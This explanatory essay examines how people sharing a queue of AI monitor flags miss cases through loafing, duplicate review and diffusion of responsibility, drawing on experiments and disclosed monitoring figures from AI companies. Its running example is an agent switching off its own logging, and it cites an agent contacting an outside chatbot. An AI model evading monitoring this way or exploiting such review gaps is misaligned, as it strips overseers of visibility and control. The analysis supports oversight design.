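# Coordination Failures Among Reviewers Who Share a Queue of AI Flags

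## What can go wrong when several reviewers share a queue of AI flags?

Companies that deploy AI systems often use a second automated system to monitor them. When the monitor detects something that looks harmful, it flags it, and the flag usually goes into a queue that people, and increasingly other AI systems, review. A coordination failure occurs when a harmful case gets past these reviewers because of how they share the work, even though they had the skill and time to catch it.

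### The path of a flag

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, to speed up a slow program. The agent does so, but it also switches off a logging tool that records its actions. Another AI model, the monitor, reads the transcript and raises a flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines a flag as output that the monitoring system has marked as potentially harmful. A flag is only a suspicion, and it can cover a single answer, a whole conversation or a long run of actions.

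Much of this monitoring happens after the fact. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. The monitor reviews actions that the agent has already taken and does not stop them midway. So by the time anyone sees the flag, the logging tool is already off, and it may stay off until someone acts. Some flags never reach a person, because later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged.

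A flag that passes the filters enters a shared queue, a list of cases from which several reviewers take their work. A reviewer (much of the literature uses "overseer") is the person or AI system that reads a flagged case and decides what it is. The first step is triage, which means quickly sorting cases into those to close, examine or escalate. The word is common in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. There, the first stage of triage ends when an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it for deeper analysis (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*). Wrongly closing an alert is worse than escalating a harmless one, which takes up a colleague's time, because the closed alert may never be looked at again.

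A reviewer who decides to examine a case should claim it by marking it visibly, so that others leave it alone. Some software has a button for this. Reviewers can also tell each other who has which case. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) describes a security analyst's day in which the shift begins with a briefing on the open alerts, their ticket numbers and the people assigned to them. Without a mark or a briefing, the incoming team could not tell a half-finished investigation from an untouched one.

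Reading the transcript is the slow part of reviewing a flag. The reviewer looks for context around the suspicious moment, such as an engineer's approval to switch off the logging tool. Security analysts see such cases all the time. Tsegai and colleagues call an alert a "benign trigger" when it correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity behind it is legitimate. Only local context can show whether an alert is one. Once the reviewer has enough context, they decide whether the agent's action was harmless, an honest mistake, or an attempt to avoid being monitored.

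After a reviewer reaches a verdict, someone still has to switch the logging tool back on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits human oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A case can stall between any two of these steps. Once the reviewer has decided, they either close the case or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. Often they have to escalate. The first-line analysts in *Ask Me Anything* have little or no authority to act on a suspected attack, so they open a case file and assign it to an investigator.

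From then on the case needs an owner, one named person who is accountable for it until it is closed or handed on. Claiming the case is not enough, because a claim only tells colleagues who is reading it and can lapse when the reading is done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), in its advice on running AI agents that write software, warns that if nobody can name the owner of a decision, escalation cannot end in a verdict for which anyone is accountable.

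### Five reviewers and a hundred flags

Suppose five reviewers share a queue of 100 flags a day. Three of the flags are serious, and nobody knows beforehand which three. Each reviewer can read 20 flags a day carefully, so the team has just enough time to read every flag once. Real queues can be far larger. At the AI company Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. This example uses small numbers because they make it easier to see where a case goes missing.

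In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked 120 AI-generated video advertisements with the help of findings from AI judges. Seventy-eight of the ads had three reviews, two had two, and 40 had one. The 278 reviews would have been enough to give every ad two. A team may want more reviews of some items than others, but for those 40 ads the verdict depended on one person's opinion. The judges had flagged 91% of the scenes in which a reviewer found the product wrong, yet reviewers found most of the problems in the scripts without help from a flag. Even a well-organised team would have missed those problems if it had opened only flagged items.

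Back to the five reviewers, and to four ways in which they can do worse than they should.

Reviewers who share a queue may read less carefully. Suppose a team decides that two people should read every flag that the monitor scores as high-risk, and each knows about the other. A reviewer who would have read the whole transcript if working alone now skims it, expecting the colleague to catch whatever the skim misses, and the colleague reasons the same way. Psychologists use the term social loafing for this drop in effort on a task whose result is shared. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people who watched over an automated process with a partner, and expected no feedback on their own work, detected 25% fewer of its failures than people who watched alone.

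Reviewers may read the same case twice without meaning to, which is called duplicate review. If reviewers can't claim cases, two who both start at the top of the list will both open the flag about the logging tool. This differs from redundancy, which means having more than one reviewer read a case on purpose. Duplicate review is hard for the reviewers to notice, because both did honest work and may well have reached the right verdict.

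Reviewers may leave cases unread. If they have time for exactly 100 readings and there are 100 flags, every accidental second reading leaves another flag unread. If each of the five reviewers picked 20 flags at random, without seeing what the others picked, about a third of the queue would go unread on an average day, including, on average, one of the three serious flags. The usual measure is coverage, the share of flagged cases that at least one reviewer reads. Coverage can also fall without duplication. For example, every reviewer may skip a 300-page transcript for something shorter, believing that somebody else will read it.

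Reviewers may also read a case, understand it, and do nothing. Three reviewers open the transcript in which the agent switched off its own logging. All three think it looks bad, but each assumes that one of the others has told the engineers. This is called diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. It is the hardest of the four failures to detect, because every case is read and every individual judgement is correct. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a worked example of an AI system that scores job applicants. When they wrote down who was supposed to do what, they saw that two people both held the formal role of overseer and that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

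### Telling a coordination failure from other failures

A reviewer who works alone also misses things. People tire, are poor at watching for rare events over long stretches, and may lack the knowledge a case calls for. False alarms also wear them down. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Analysts who face a stream like that start to skim by severity score or suppress whole classes of alerts. Reviewers can also become complacent. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, treat complacency as a learned habit, in which someone who has seen a machine be right many times stops checking it properly. They distinguish it from social loafing, which requires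 a second person.

Understaffing is a separate problem that better coordination cannot solve. If the queue grows to 200 flags a day and the five reviewers can still read only 100, at least 100 flags a day will go unread however the reviewers divide the work. The remedy has to be less work or more reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

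A team has a coordination failure if the same reviewers, with the same skills, hours and monitor, would do better if the only change were who reads which flags and who answers for them. The size of the failure is how much better they would do. In the overloaded queue of 200 flags, for example, if 20 of the five reviewers' 100 readings are accidental repeats, the team reads only 80 different flags and leaves 120 unread. Understaffing accounts for 100 of those, and poor coordination for the other 20. A manager who looked only at the total would probably ask for more staff, and the larger team would still repeat readings.

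Common measures do not distinguish a team that is too small from one that is badly organised. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue through three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. A team lead would watch the undecided share for signs of trouble in a shared queue, but it comes out the same in both cases.

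The experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* comes close to running the test. Some of the participants with partners expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs then did catch more than single workers. The task and the number of people were the same as for the pairs that loafed; only what each person expected to answer for had changed. (The comparison was between groups of similar people, not the same people twice, which is as near as most studies get.)

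Some failures are hard to classify. Missing a problem in a flagged virology transcript reflects a lack of expertise if nobody on the team knows any virology, but it is a coordination failure if one of the five reviewers is a virologist and the case went to someone else. Fatigue can also be a coordination failure, since a better rota may relieve it without adding hours. The test sorts failures by what would fix them, so two that feel the same to the reviewer can be classified differently. Gaube and colleagues give an example of both kinds from air traffic control, where oversight may fail because it is unclear which duties belong to the controller and which to the supervisor, or because the controller has too much to do. Redrawing the duties would deal with the first problem but probably not the second.

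### Parallel, sequential and tiered review

In the simplest shared queue, one reviewer reads each case. Many organisations want more than one reviewer for at least some cases, and findings about one way of arranging multiple reviews often do not apply to another.

In parallel review, two or more people read the same case separately, without waiting for each other. The idea comes from engineering, where two independent components that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred. Cymek and colleagues explain that this calculation doesn't hold for people, because reviewers who know about each other are no longer independent. That knowledge can change how hard each of them works. Parallel review also takes at least twice as many readings as single review, so the team of five, with its 100 readings, could give every flag two readers only if the queue held no more than 50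 flags.

In sequential review, a second reader checks work that the first has finished. The second reader can usually see the first verdict. If the organisation hides it, the process is called a blind second review. The order of readers seems to matter. *Redundant systems influences on performance* reports an experiment on how a person's position in a chain of checks affects routine error-checking. The results showed that such a system can make accountability clearer or obscure it. People who felt accountable spent longer on the task and were more accurate.

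Tiered review sends only some cases to a second reader. In the security centres that *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes, first-tier analysts, often junior, sort the alerts and pass the harder or more severe ones to a second tier for investigation, while the most experienced people handle major incidents and look for threats that triggered no alert. This makes efficient use of scarce experts. For example, two of the five reviewers might sort all 100 flags quickly and leave the other three to read the 30 that look worst. But the senior reader never sees what the junior reader closed, so a second tier can correct needless escalations but not mistaken closures. Results showing that two readers working in parallel do better than one are therefore weak evidence about a tiered queue, where most cases get only one reader.

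As far as AI companies' disclosures show, their own review is largely tiered, with AI agents often making the first pass and people reading a small part of what remains. Hardly any of the research on shared checking was done in that setting. It comes from security operations, medicine, content moderation and laboratory tasks, such as the simulated chemical plant that Cymek and colleagues gave to 36 participants, nearly all of them students. *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for content moderation, defines that work as reviewing what users post online against a platform's policies. Even in these older fields, there is less evidence than the popularity of double-checking would suggest. When McMullan, Urwin and colleagues searched for quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare, they found nine: two from aviation, three on tasks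 in chemical manufacturing and four on proofreading. Findings about how people behave when they share a task probably apply to AI flags better than any particular error rate does. Misprints aren't deliberately hidden from proofreaders, whereas AI companies read their agents' transcripts partly out of concern, as GovAI notes, that a model might be sabotaging their attempts to understand it.

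## Who reviews AI flags today, and how many do they reach?

AI companies have at least two kinds of shared queue. One holds flags on the AI agents that write code and run experiments for the company's staff. The other holds flags on conversations between a chatbot and members of the public. Different people review the two queues, and they can take different actions. The companies have published far more numbers about the agents than about the conversations.

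### Flags on a company's own agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Nobody can read everything that many agents do, so other AI models read it first. Anthropic described this process in its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to mid-July, and the blogger thezvi summarises the passage in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

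Two monitors, both versions of Anthropic's model Claude, read agents' transcripts after the fact. One reads only what the agent wrote, and the other also reads the agent's instructions. They look for agents that deceive the user, sabotage their own task, weaken the company's security or try to make themselves harder to observe. A second stage filters out the common kinds of false alarm and passes the rest to a summarising tool. The tool summarises each transcript and then summarises the summaries, so that a person can start from a short overview and look more closely at whatever seems worst.

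The human reviewers at the end of this chain are AI control researchers, who study how to prevent an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. They read "on the order of 50 trajectories per week", each the full run of an agent's actions on a task, and escalate some of them. Reading flags is presumably only part of their job.

People review almost none of the flags in the queue. The automated filter drops flags it classifies as false alarms, as a first-line analyst does in a security centre. If the filter counts as a reviewer, nearly every flag gets some sort of review.

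thezvi also reports that the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, and that it loses some genuine cases along with them. A cut of that size would reduce 100,000 flags a week to about 540, which is still ten times what people read. Perhaps the researchers take only the top of a ranked list. Or perhaps Anthropic measured the factor of 185 on a different mix of transcripts, in which case the two numbers don't belong in the same sum.

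Problems can also reach people by routes other than the monitors. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has separate sections on monitoring proposed code changes, security monitoring, reports from outside users, and what employees notice during ordinary work. A single incident could therefore turn up twice, once as a flag and once as a colleague's complaint, and someone would have to notice that both were about the same incident.

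### What the percentages measure

Anthropic's review rate of 0.05%, or one flag in 2,000, is calculated from numbers in two different documents. The 50 trajectories a week are from the August risk report. Pistillo and colleagues take the 100,000 flags a week from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes that AI companies publish three things, including how well they oversee their agents. It appeared in mid-September, when *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covered it.

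That figure is rough, though none of the uncertainties would bring it near 1%. "On the order of 50" could mean 20 or 150, which would put the share between 0.02% and 0.15%. The flags are on transcripts while the researchers read trajectories, and a long trajectory might fill more than one transcript. Anthropic also expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If that happened between the two counts, the 50 readings came from a smaller pool of flags than the 100,000.

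The share reviewed is much smaller when measured against all the agents' transcripts. Anthropic has not published that total, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it from the flag rate. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts that week. Fifty readings are between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of that total, or one transcript in every one to two million. The estimate covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

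Pistillo and colleagues infer from *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories for review (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000). They show their working for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. The top of the OpenAI range is ten times the bottom, which suggests that they had only rough magnitudes to work with.

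| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at Anthropic | All transcripts on its most-used internal platform | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Cases that people read at Anthropic | Flags | about 0.05% |
| Cases that people read at Anthropic | All transcripts on that platform | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |
| Cases that OpenAI escalated for review | Its internal coding agents' trajectories | 0.001% to 0.01% |

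The OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the last two rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that people at OpenAI read at least ten times as much of their agents' work as people at Anthropic do. One denominator covers only coding agents and the other covers a platform, and the two companies may divide an agent's work into units of different lengths. The OpenAI figure is also at least four months older, in a year when the use of agents grew quickly. Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, which is an upper limit for both companies. Their estimate for Anthropic is at least a hundred times lower than that limit.

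Reviewing only a tiny share of all activity is not alarming in itself, since most of what agents do is routine and needs no human reader. The share of flags reviewed is more informative, because a monitor has already found something suspicious in each flagged case. Whether 0.05% is enough depends on how reliably the filters put the serious cases among the 50.

The low number also changes which coordination failures are likely. Anthropic has not disclosed how many researchers read the 50 trajectories, but suppose there are five. Each would read two per working day, and a group that small could agree on who reads what by talking. Two researchers should rarely read the same trajectory by accident, though each repeat would use up 2% of the week's human attention. The larger risk would probably be in what the filters pass to the group and in what happens to a case after the group escalates it.

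### How long a flagged action waits

The companies have disclosed some information about waiting times. Pistillo and colleagues divide the wait into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy.

Anthropic reports that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. This time is measured from the transcript, so it covers the first two parts together and excludes the remedy. It also covers only the flags that somebody reads, and nobody reads the other 99.95% or so.

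OpenAI's figures are much shorter. Its monitors reportedly go through a full conversation within 30 minutes of its end and notify staff of anything concerning. The staff should then either establish quickly that it is a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. A reading that comes days later can still reveal a pattern or improve the monitor, but the agent has usually finished by then. A notification can reach someone while there is still something to stop. (Anthropic's monitors send notifications as well, so the difference is not simply one between the two companies.)

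Only one published case has times for the flag, the start of human review and the shutdown. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI killed the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly all of the delay therefore came after the review began. The reviewer may have needed that time to work out what the agent was doing or to find someone with the authority to stop it, so the delay was not necessarily a failure to act, even though it was five times the 30 minutes that staff are supposed to take. In the passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, the reviewer is identified only as "a person". This is also a single incident that OpenAI chose to publish, so it may not be typical.

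Pistillo and colleagues worry that a surge would lengthen these times. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can read only 50 a week, so clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. However, an ordinary week at Anthropic already brings 100,000 flags, twenty times as many, and filters remove nearly all of them before anyone looks. A surge would overwhelm the researchers only if thousands of its flags got through those filters. Flags from one incident would also tend to resemble each other, so someone who had understood ten of them could perhaps deal with the rest as a group. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that it would be enough. The severity of a surge depends a good deal on whether the queue groups related flags, which neither company has disclosed.

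### Flagged conversations with users

In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI described how it handles dangerous conversations. When its automated systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they route the conversation to a special pipeline, where a small team trained in the company's usage policies reads it. The reviewers can take action, including banning the account. If they conclude that someone faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases, for privacy reasons. OpenAI also has a round-the-clock escalation team.

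These reviewers have more power over a case than the first-line security analysts of the previous section, who can mostly only pass cases on. They also have to make a harder decision, whether to report a user to the police. The company can ban an account quickly and undo the ban later, but a police report exposes a private person to an investigation because of what they typed, and someone has to decide that the person meant it. Cases can stall at this decision after several people have read them, as happened before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

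The only recent figure covers the last step of review. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline, so the referral rate is unknown. It would be about one in ten if the team read 2,000 conversations that quarter, and about one in a thousand if it read 200,000. A rise in the next count would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more threats, more reviewers or a lower bar for calling the police. Reports are due to begin in early 2027, and they would be more useful if they included the number of conversations flagged and the number read.

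Journalists describe the work as less orderly. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from the Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting, describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. If the headline is right, some conversations are read too late for anyone to help, but that is a journalist's judgement, and OpenAI has published no waiting times to check it against.

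This looks like understaffing, but as in the overloaded queue of 200 flags, the backlog would hide any conversations the team missed because reviewers accidentally repeated each other's work. Reading order also matters more when a team is behind, because if the team never clears its queue, where it starts determines which cases nobody will see.

Anthropic has described a similar process for one product. When it launched computer use, a feature with which Claude operates a computer for the user, Anthropic summarised activity in layers, much as it does for its own agents, and used the summaries to identify users who might be doing harm. It then reviewed those users and took action against them if it confirmed a violation. Each item in this queue is a user's pattern of activity, whereas OpenAI's pipeline, as described, routes conversations, although any ban applies to the account. If one user's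 six worrying conversations go to six different reviewers, each reviewer might see something ambiguous, while a single reviewer with all six would see a plan. A queue of users avoids this problem. OpenAI may well show its reviewers the rest of an account's history, but this isn't clear from its short public description.

### No published measurement of coordination

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well the reviewers of either queue coordinate. Apollo Research has tested automated review tools at both Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting known failures into real agent transcripts and counting how many the tools missed. Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run such a test, or at least shared one, on the people who read what the monitors pass on. Apollo does this kind of testing and may want more of it, but the companies' own statements support the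 point. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

For both queues, the companies have left out most of what an outsider would need to look for the failures in the five-reviewer example. They have not disclosed how cases reach particular reviewers, whether reviewers can claim them, or whether a second person ever reads the same case, on purpose or by accident. As a result, there is also no figure for how often two reviewers disagree. Waiting times are available for the agents, as given above, but not for user conversations.

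Some of this information may exist but not be public. The public version of Anthropic's August report is redacted, and any queue that records who opened each case and when has the data needed to count repeat reviews and unread flags. These teams may also coordinate well. A handful of researchers reading 50 trajectories a week might need only a chat channel, and a company has little reason to write about a process that causes no problems.

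Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures are voluntary, occasional, and based on each company's own measures. They propose a common standard that would require companies to report their waiting times to the government and to count separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a person. The separate count would help show what happens to the 99.95%. The standard would not reveal whether two people had read the same case while another case went unread. Outside evaluators might find that out sooner. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access to internal processes and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could ask to see the queue's records.

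## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

The evidence closest to the review of AI flags comes from a series of experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin, in which people supervised an automated process alone or with a partner. In several experiments, people with a partner checked less than those working alone. The size of the reduction depended on what partners could see of each other's work and whether anyone would look at their own.

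### Supervising a machine with a partner

The participants ran three parts of a simulated chemical plant at once. They did sums to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and supervised an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To check the diagnosis, participants had to click two buttons to reveal the raw readings. If they clicked nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon took its place. Checking was easy, but it took time from the other two tasks, much as reading a flagged transcript takes a researcher away from research.

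Cymek and colleagues told some of their 36 participants that they alone were responsible for the chambers. They told the others that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same chambers, and that an error caught by either of them would count for both. The system worked through 144 chambers in 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people with a partner checked 85. The pairs checked 125 different chambers between them, which is more than 112, but the difference was small enough to be chance. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had picked their chambers independently, they would have covered about 137.

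Pairs did better than single workers for the first eight minutes, before the loafing set in. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, while people with partners checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' lead disappeared. A ten-minute trial would therefore have made paired review look more effective than it turned out to be.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports two experiments that did include failures. The 25% drop in detection described earlier occurred in these experiments, among people who expected only the pair's joint result to be evaluated. Those people also made fewer checks. Even when both partners' detections were combined, the pair did no better than one person.

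The pairs who expected individual feedback kept the advantage of having two people. They were due to receive the feedback only after the experiment, so it can't have taught them to check better, and expecting it was enough. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already reported a similar result with 46 people in the same kind of plant, where the prospect of feedback reduced the loafing.

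All of these experiments used pairs, and larger groups might do worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. If each person who joins a crew makes its members about 15% less reliable, a second and third member still help, but adding more makes the crew worse, until it does worse than one person. The 15% is an assumption that the Berlin experiments did not test.

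### Checking after someone else has checked

In the plant, partners worked at the same time. In 2022 Cymek and Manzey published two experiments on sequential review, again with three tasks at once, one of them a quality check on chemicals. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. When the second checker could not see the first one's ratings, neither of them slacked. When second checkers saw the ratings of a partner who was nearly always right, they checked much less, missed more defects and did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. The first checkers, who knew that someone would see their ratings, worked as hard as people on their own. Even with the loafing, pairs found more defects than people working alone in both experiments.

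Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), who went on to test a robot as the partner, report in *Lean back or lean in?* that second checkers did less as the session went on and they saw how rarely their partner made a mistake. Other experiments also suggest that people respond to how good a partner turns out to be. Cymek describes one in which second readers of a document spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first reader was highly reliable, but not if the first reader was less reliable. In another, people searched ultrasound images of a copper part for flaws after a first inspector had found only 66% of them. Participants who were told that this inspector was highly experienced found as many flaws as everyone else. They could see what the inspector had missed. So the better the first reviewer is, the less likely the second may be to catch the mistakes that remain.

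Cymek then tested whether people loaf if they have nothing else to do. In two experiments with about 60 people each, the only task was to find the letter E in blurred images made to resemble mammograms. Nine images in ten contained no E. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, nobody loafed, just as in 2022.

When second inspectors could see a partner's marks, the results were less clear than in the plant. A script generated the marks so that every partner was equally reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone would indicate loafing, but it could be chance. First inspectors may have worked harder than usual because someone was going to see their marks. In the last quarter of the session, the scripted partner stopped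 marking anything, as a tired colleague might. Second inspectors then found 3.1 of the nine letters on average, and people working alone found 3.2.

Cymek suspects that people loafed more in the plant because they were busier, though the experiments also differed in other ways. If busyness is the cause, reviewers who have other work may loaf more than those who only review flags. Anthropic's readers are also researchers, so they are probably more like the people in the plant than those in the letter search.

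Asking reviewers whether they still read carefully would probably not reveal much, since every group in the letter search reported high effort. But second inspectors who could see their partner's marks agreed somewhat less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 versus 6.1 on a seven-point scale), so some may have known they were doing less.

### Witnesses to an emergency

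A reviewer who has read a transcript and seen that it is serious still has to act on it. The classic research on this step is about emergencies. It began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story prompted an experiment whose results do not depend on its accuracy.

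Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

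| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim, however, needs only one person to help, and more witnesses means more people who might. Darley and Latané calculated that if each of n witnesses helps with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)^n. For the percentages in the table, the formula gives 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. So by the time the voice cut out, the extra witnesses had made up for each person's reluctance but had not made help more likely. Earlier on, they made it less likely. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with a lone witness and zero with a group of five. These groups are hypothetical, because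 each session had only one real participant, and with 13 students in a condition the percentages are rough.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others made a person less likely to help by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers and when the situation was dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. In one of Fischer's experiments, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants watched on a screen as a man became aggressive towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of people who sat next to someone who shrugged it off. When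 the man was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

Recordings of real street conflicts are even more encouraging. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10%. On average, 16 people were present and about four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most people did nothing. The study counted calming gestures as help and friends of the people fighting as bystanders, which probably raised the 91% figure.

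AI flags lack most of the cues that prompt people to intervene in a street fight. Reviewers can't tell that a flag is serious until they read it, and usually no one is in visible danger. Reviewers at separate screens may not know whether a colleague has acted, so their situation is more like that of the students on the intercom. But they are colleagues rather than strangers, and acting on flags is their job, so the 31% figure is unlikely to apply to them.

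### Less effort and less sense of duty

Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility are easy to confuse because both make a group do less than its members could. The difference is that loafing starts before a person notices a problem, while diffusion of responsibility starts afterwards.

People can do less when they share responsibility, even if they still care about the result. In the chemical plant experiment, participants with a partner knew they weren't solely responsible for the chambers, and they checked less than people working alone. Yet they reported being just as motivated and feeling just as liable for the result. The students who did not report the seizure had listened closely. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

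They suggested three reasons why other witnesses make this harder. Each person feels only part of the responsibility, expects only part of the blame, and may think somebody else has already called for help. A student who thought so was making a reasonable guess, but it was wrong. Even so, students who thought others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected what they did.

The distinction matters for detecting these problems in a queue. Reading times might show that reviewers had begun to skim, but neither reading times nor feedback to individual reviewers on how many problems they spot would identify a flag that three reviewers read carefully and none reported.

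### The volunteer's dilemma

A problem can also go unreported when everyone involved is attentive and rational. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which this happens and links it to Darley and Latané's experiments. Each player in a group decides whether to act. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit b. Anyone who acts bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything.

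Suppose several reviewers have read the flag about the agent that switched off its logging tool. Getting the tool switched back on takes an hour of writing up the case, finding the right engineer and arguing with them. Each reviewer would spend up to five hours to get this done, so c/b is 0.2. If only one reviewer had seen the flag, that reviewer would always act, because the work takes one hour and the result is worth five to them.

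With n reviewers, each would prefer that somebody else did the work. Say that each acts with probability p. A reviewer who acts gets b − c for certain. A reviewer who doesn't act gets b as long as at least one of the others acts, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). If one option paid better than the other, everyone would choose it, and then each of them would do better to switch. So when all the reviewers behave alike, the only stable outcome is one in which the options pay the same:

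b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. Each reviewer therefore fails to act with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and all of them fail with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium, "mixed" because the reviewers choose at random. For c/b = 0.2, it gives the following:

| Reviewers who have read the flag | Chance that a given reviewer acts | Chance that nobody acts |
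|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that nobody acts on a flag. A reviewer is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the chance that all the others fail to act is exactly 20%, however many others there are. With two reviewers, each therefore fails to act 20% of the time, and both fail 4% of the time (20% of 20%). In a large group, any one reviewer is unlikely to act, so the chance that everyone fails approaches 20%. Reviewers also gain nothing on average from sharing the duty. Each ends up with b − c, the same as a reviewer working alone, because the flags that nobody handles cancel out the hours saved.

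The result depends on strong assumptions: everyone decides at the same moment without talking, has the same payoffs, and knows how many others there are, and one person's action is enough. The game also has equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the rest never do. Nothing goes wrong in those, but the group needs a way to decide who that player is, such as naming an owner.

Real reviewers can also wait to see whether somebody else acts first. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. About 84% of the groups found a volunteer, but about two thirds of those found one only in the last moments. If reviewers waited like that while an agent was still running, it could do more harm in the meantime.

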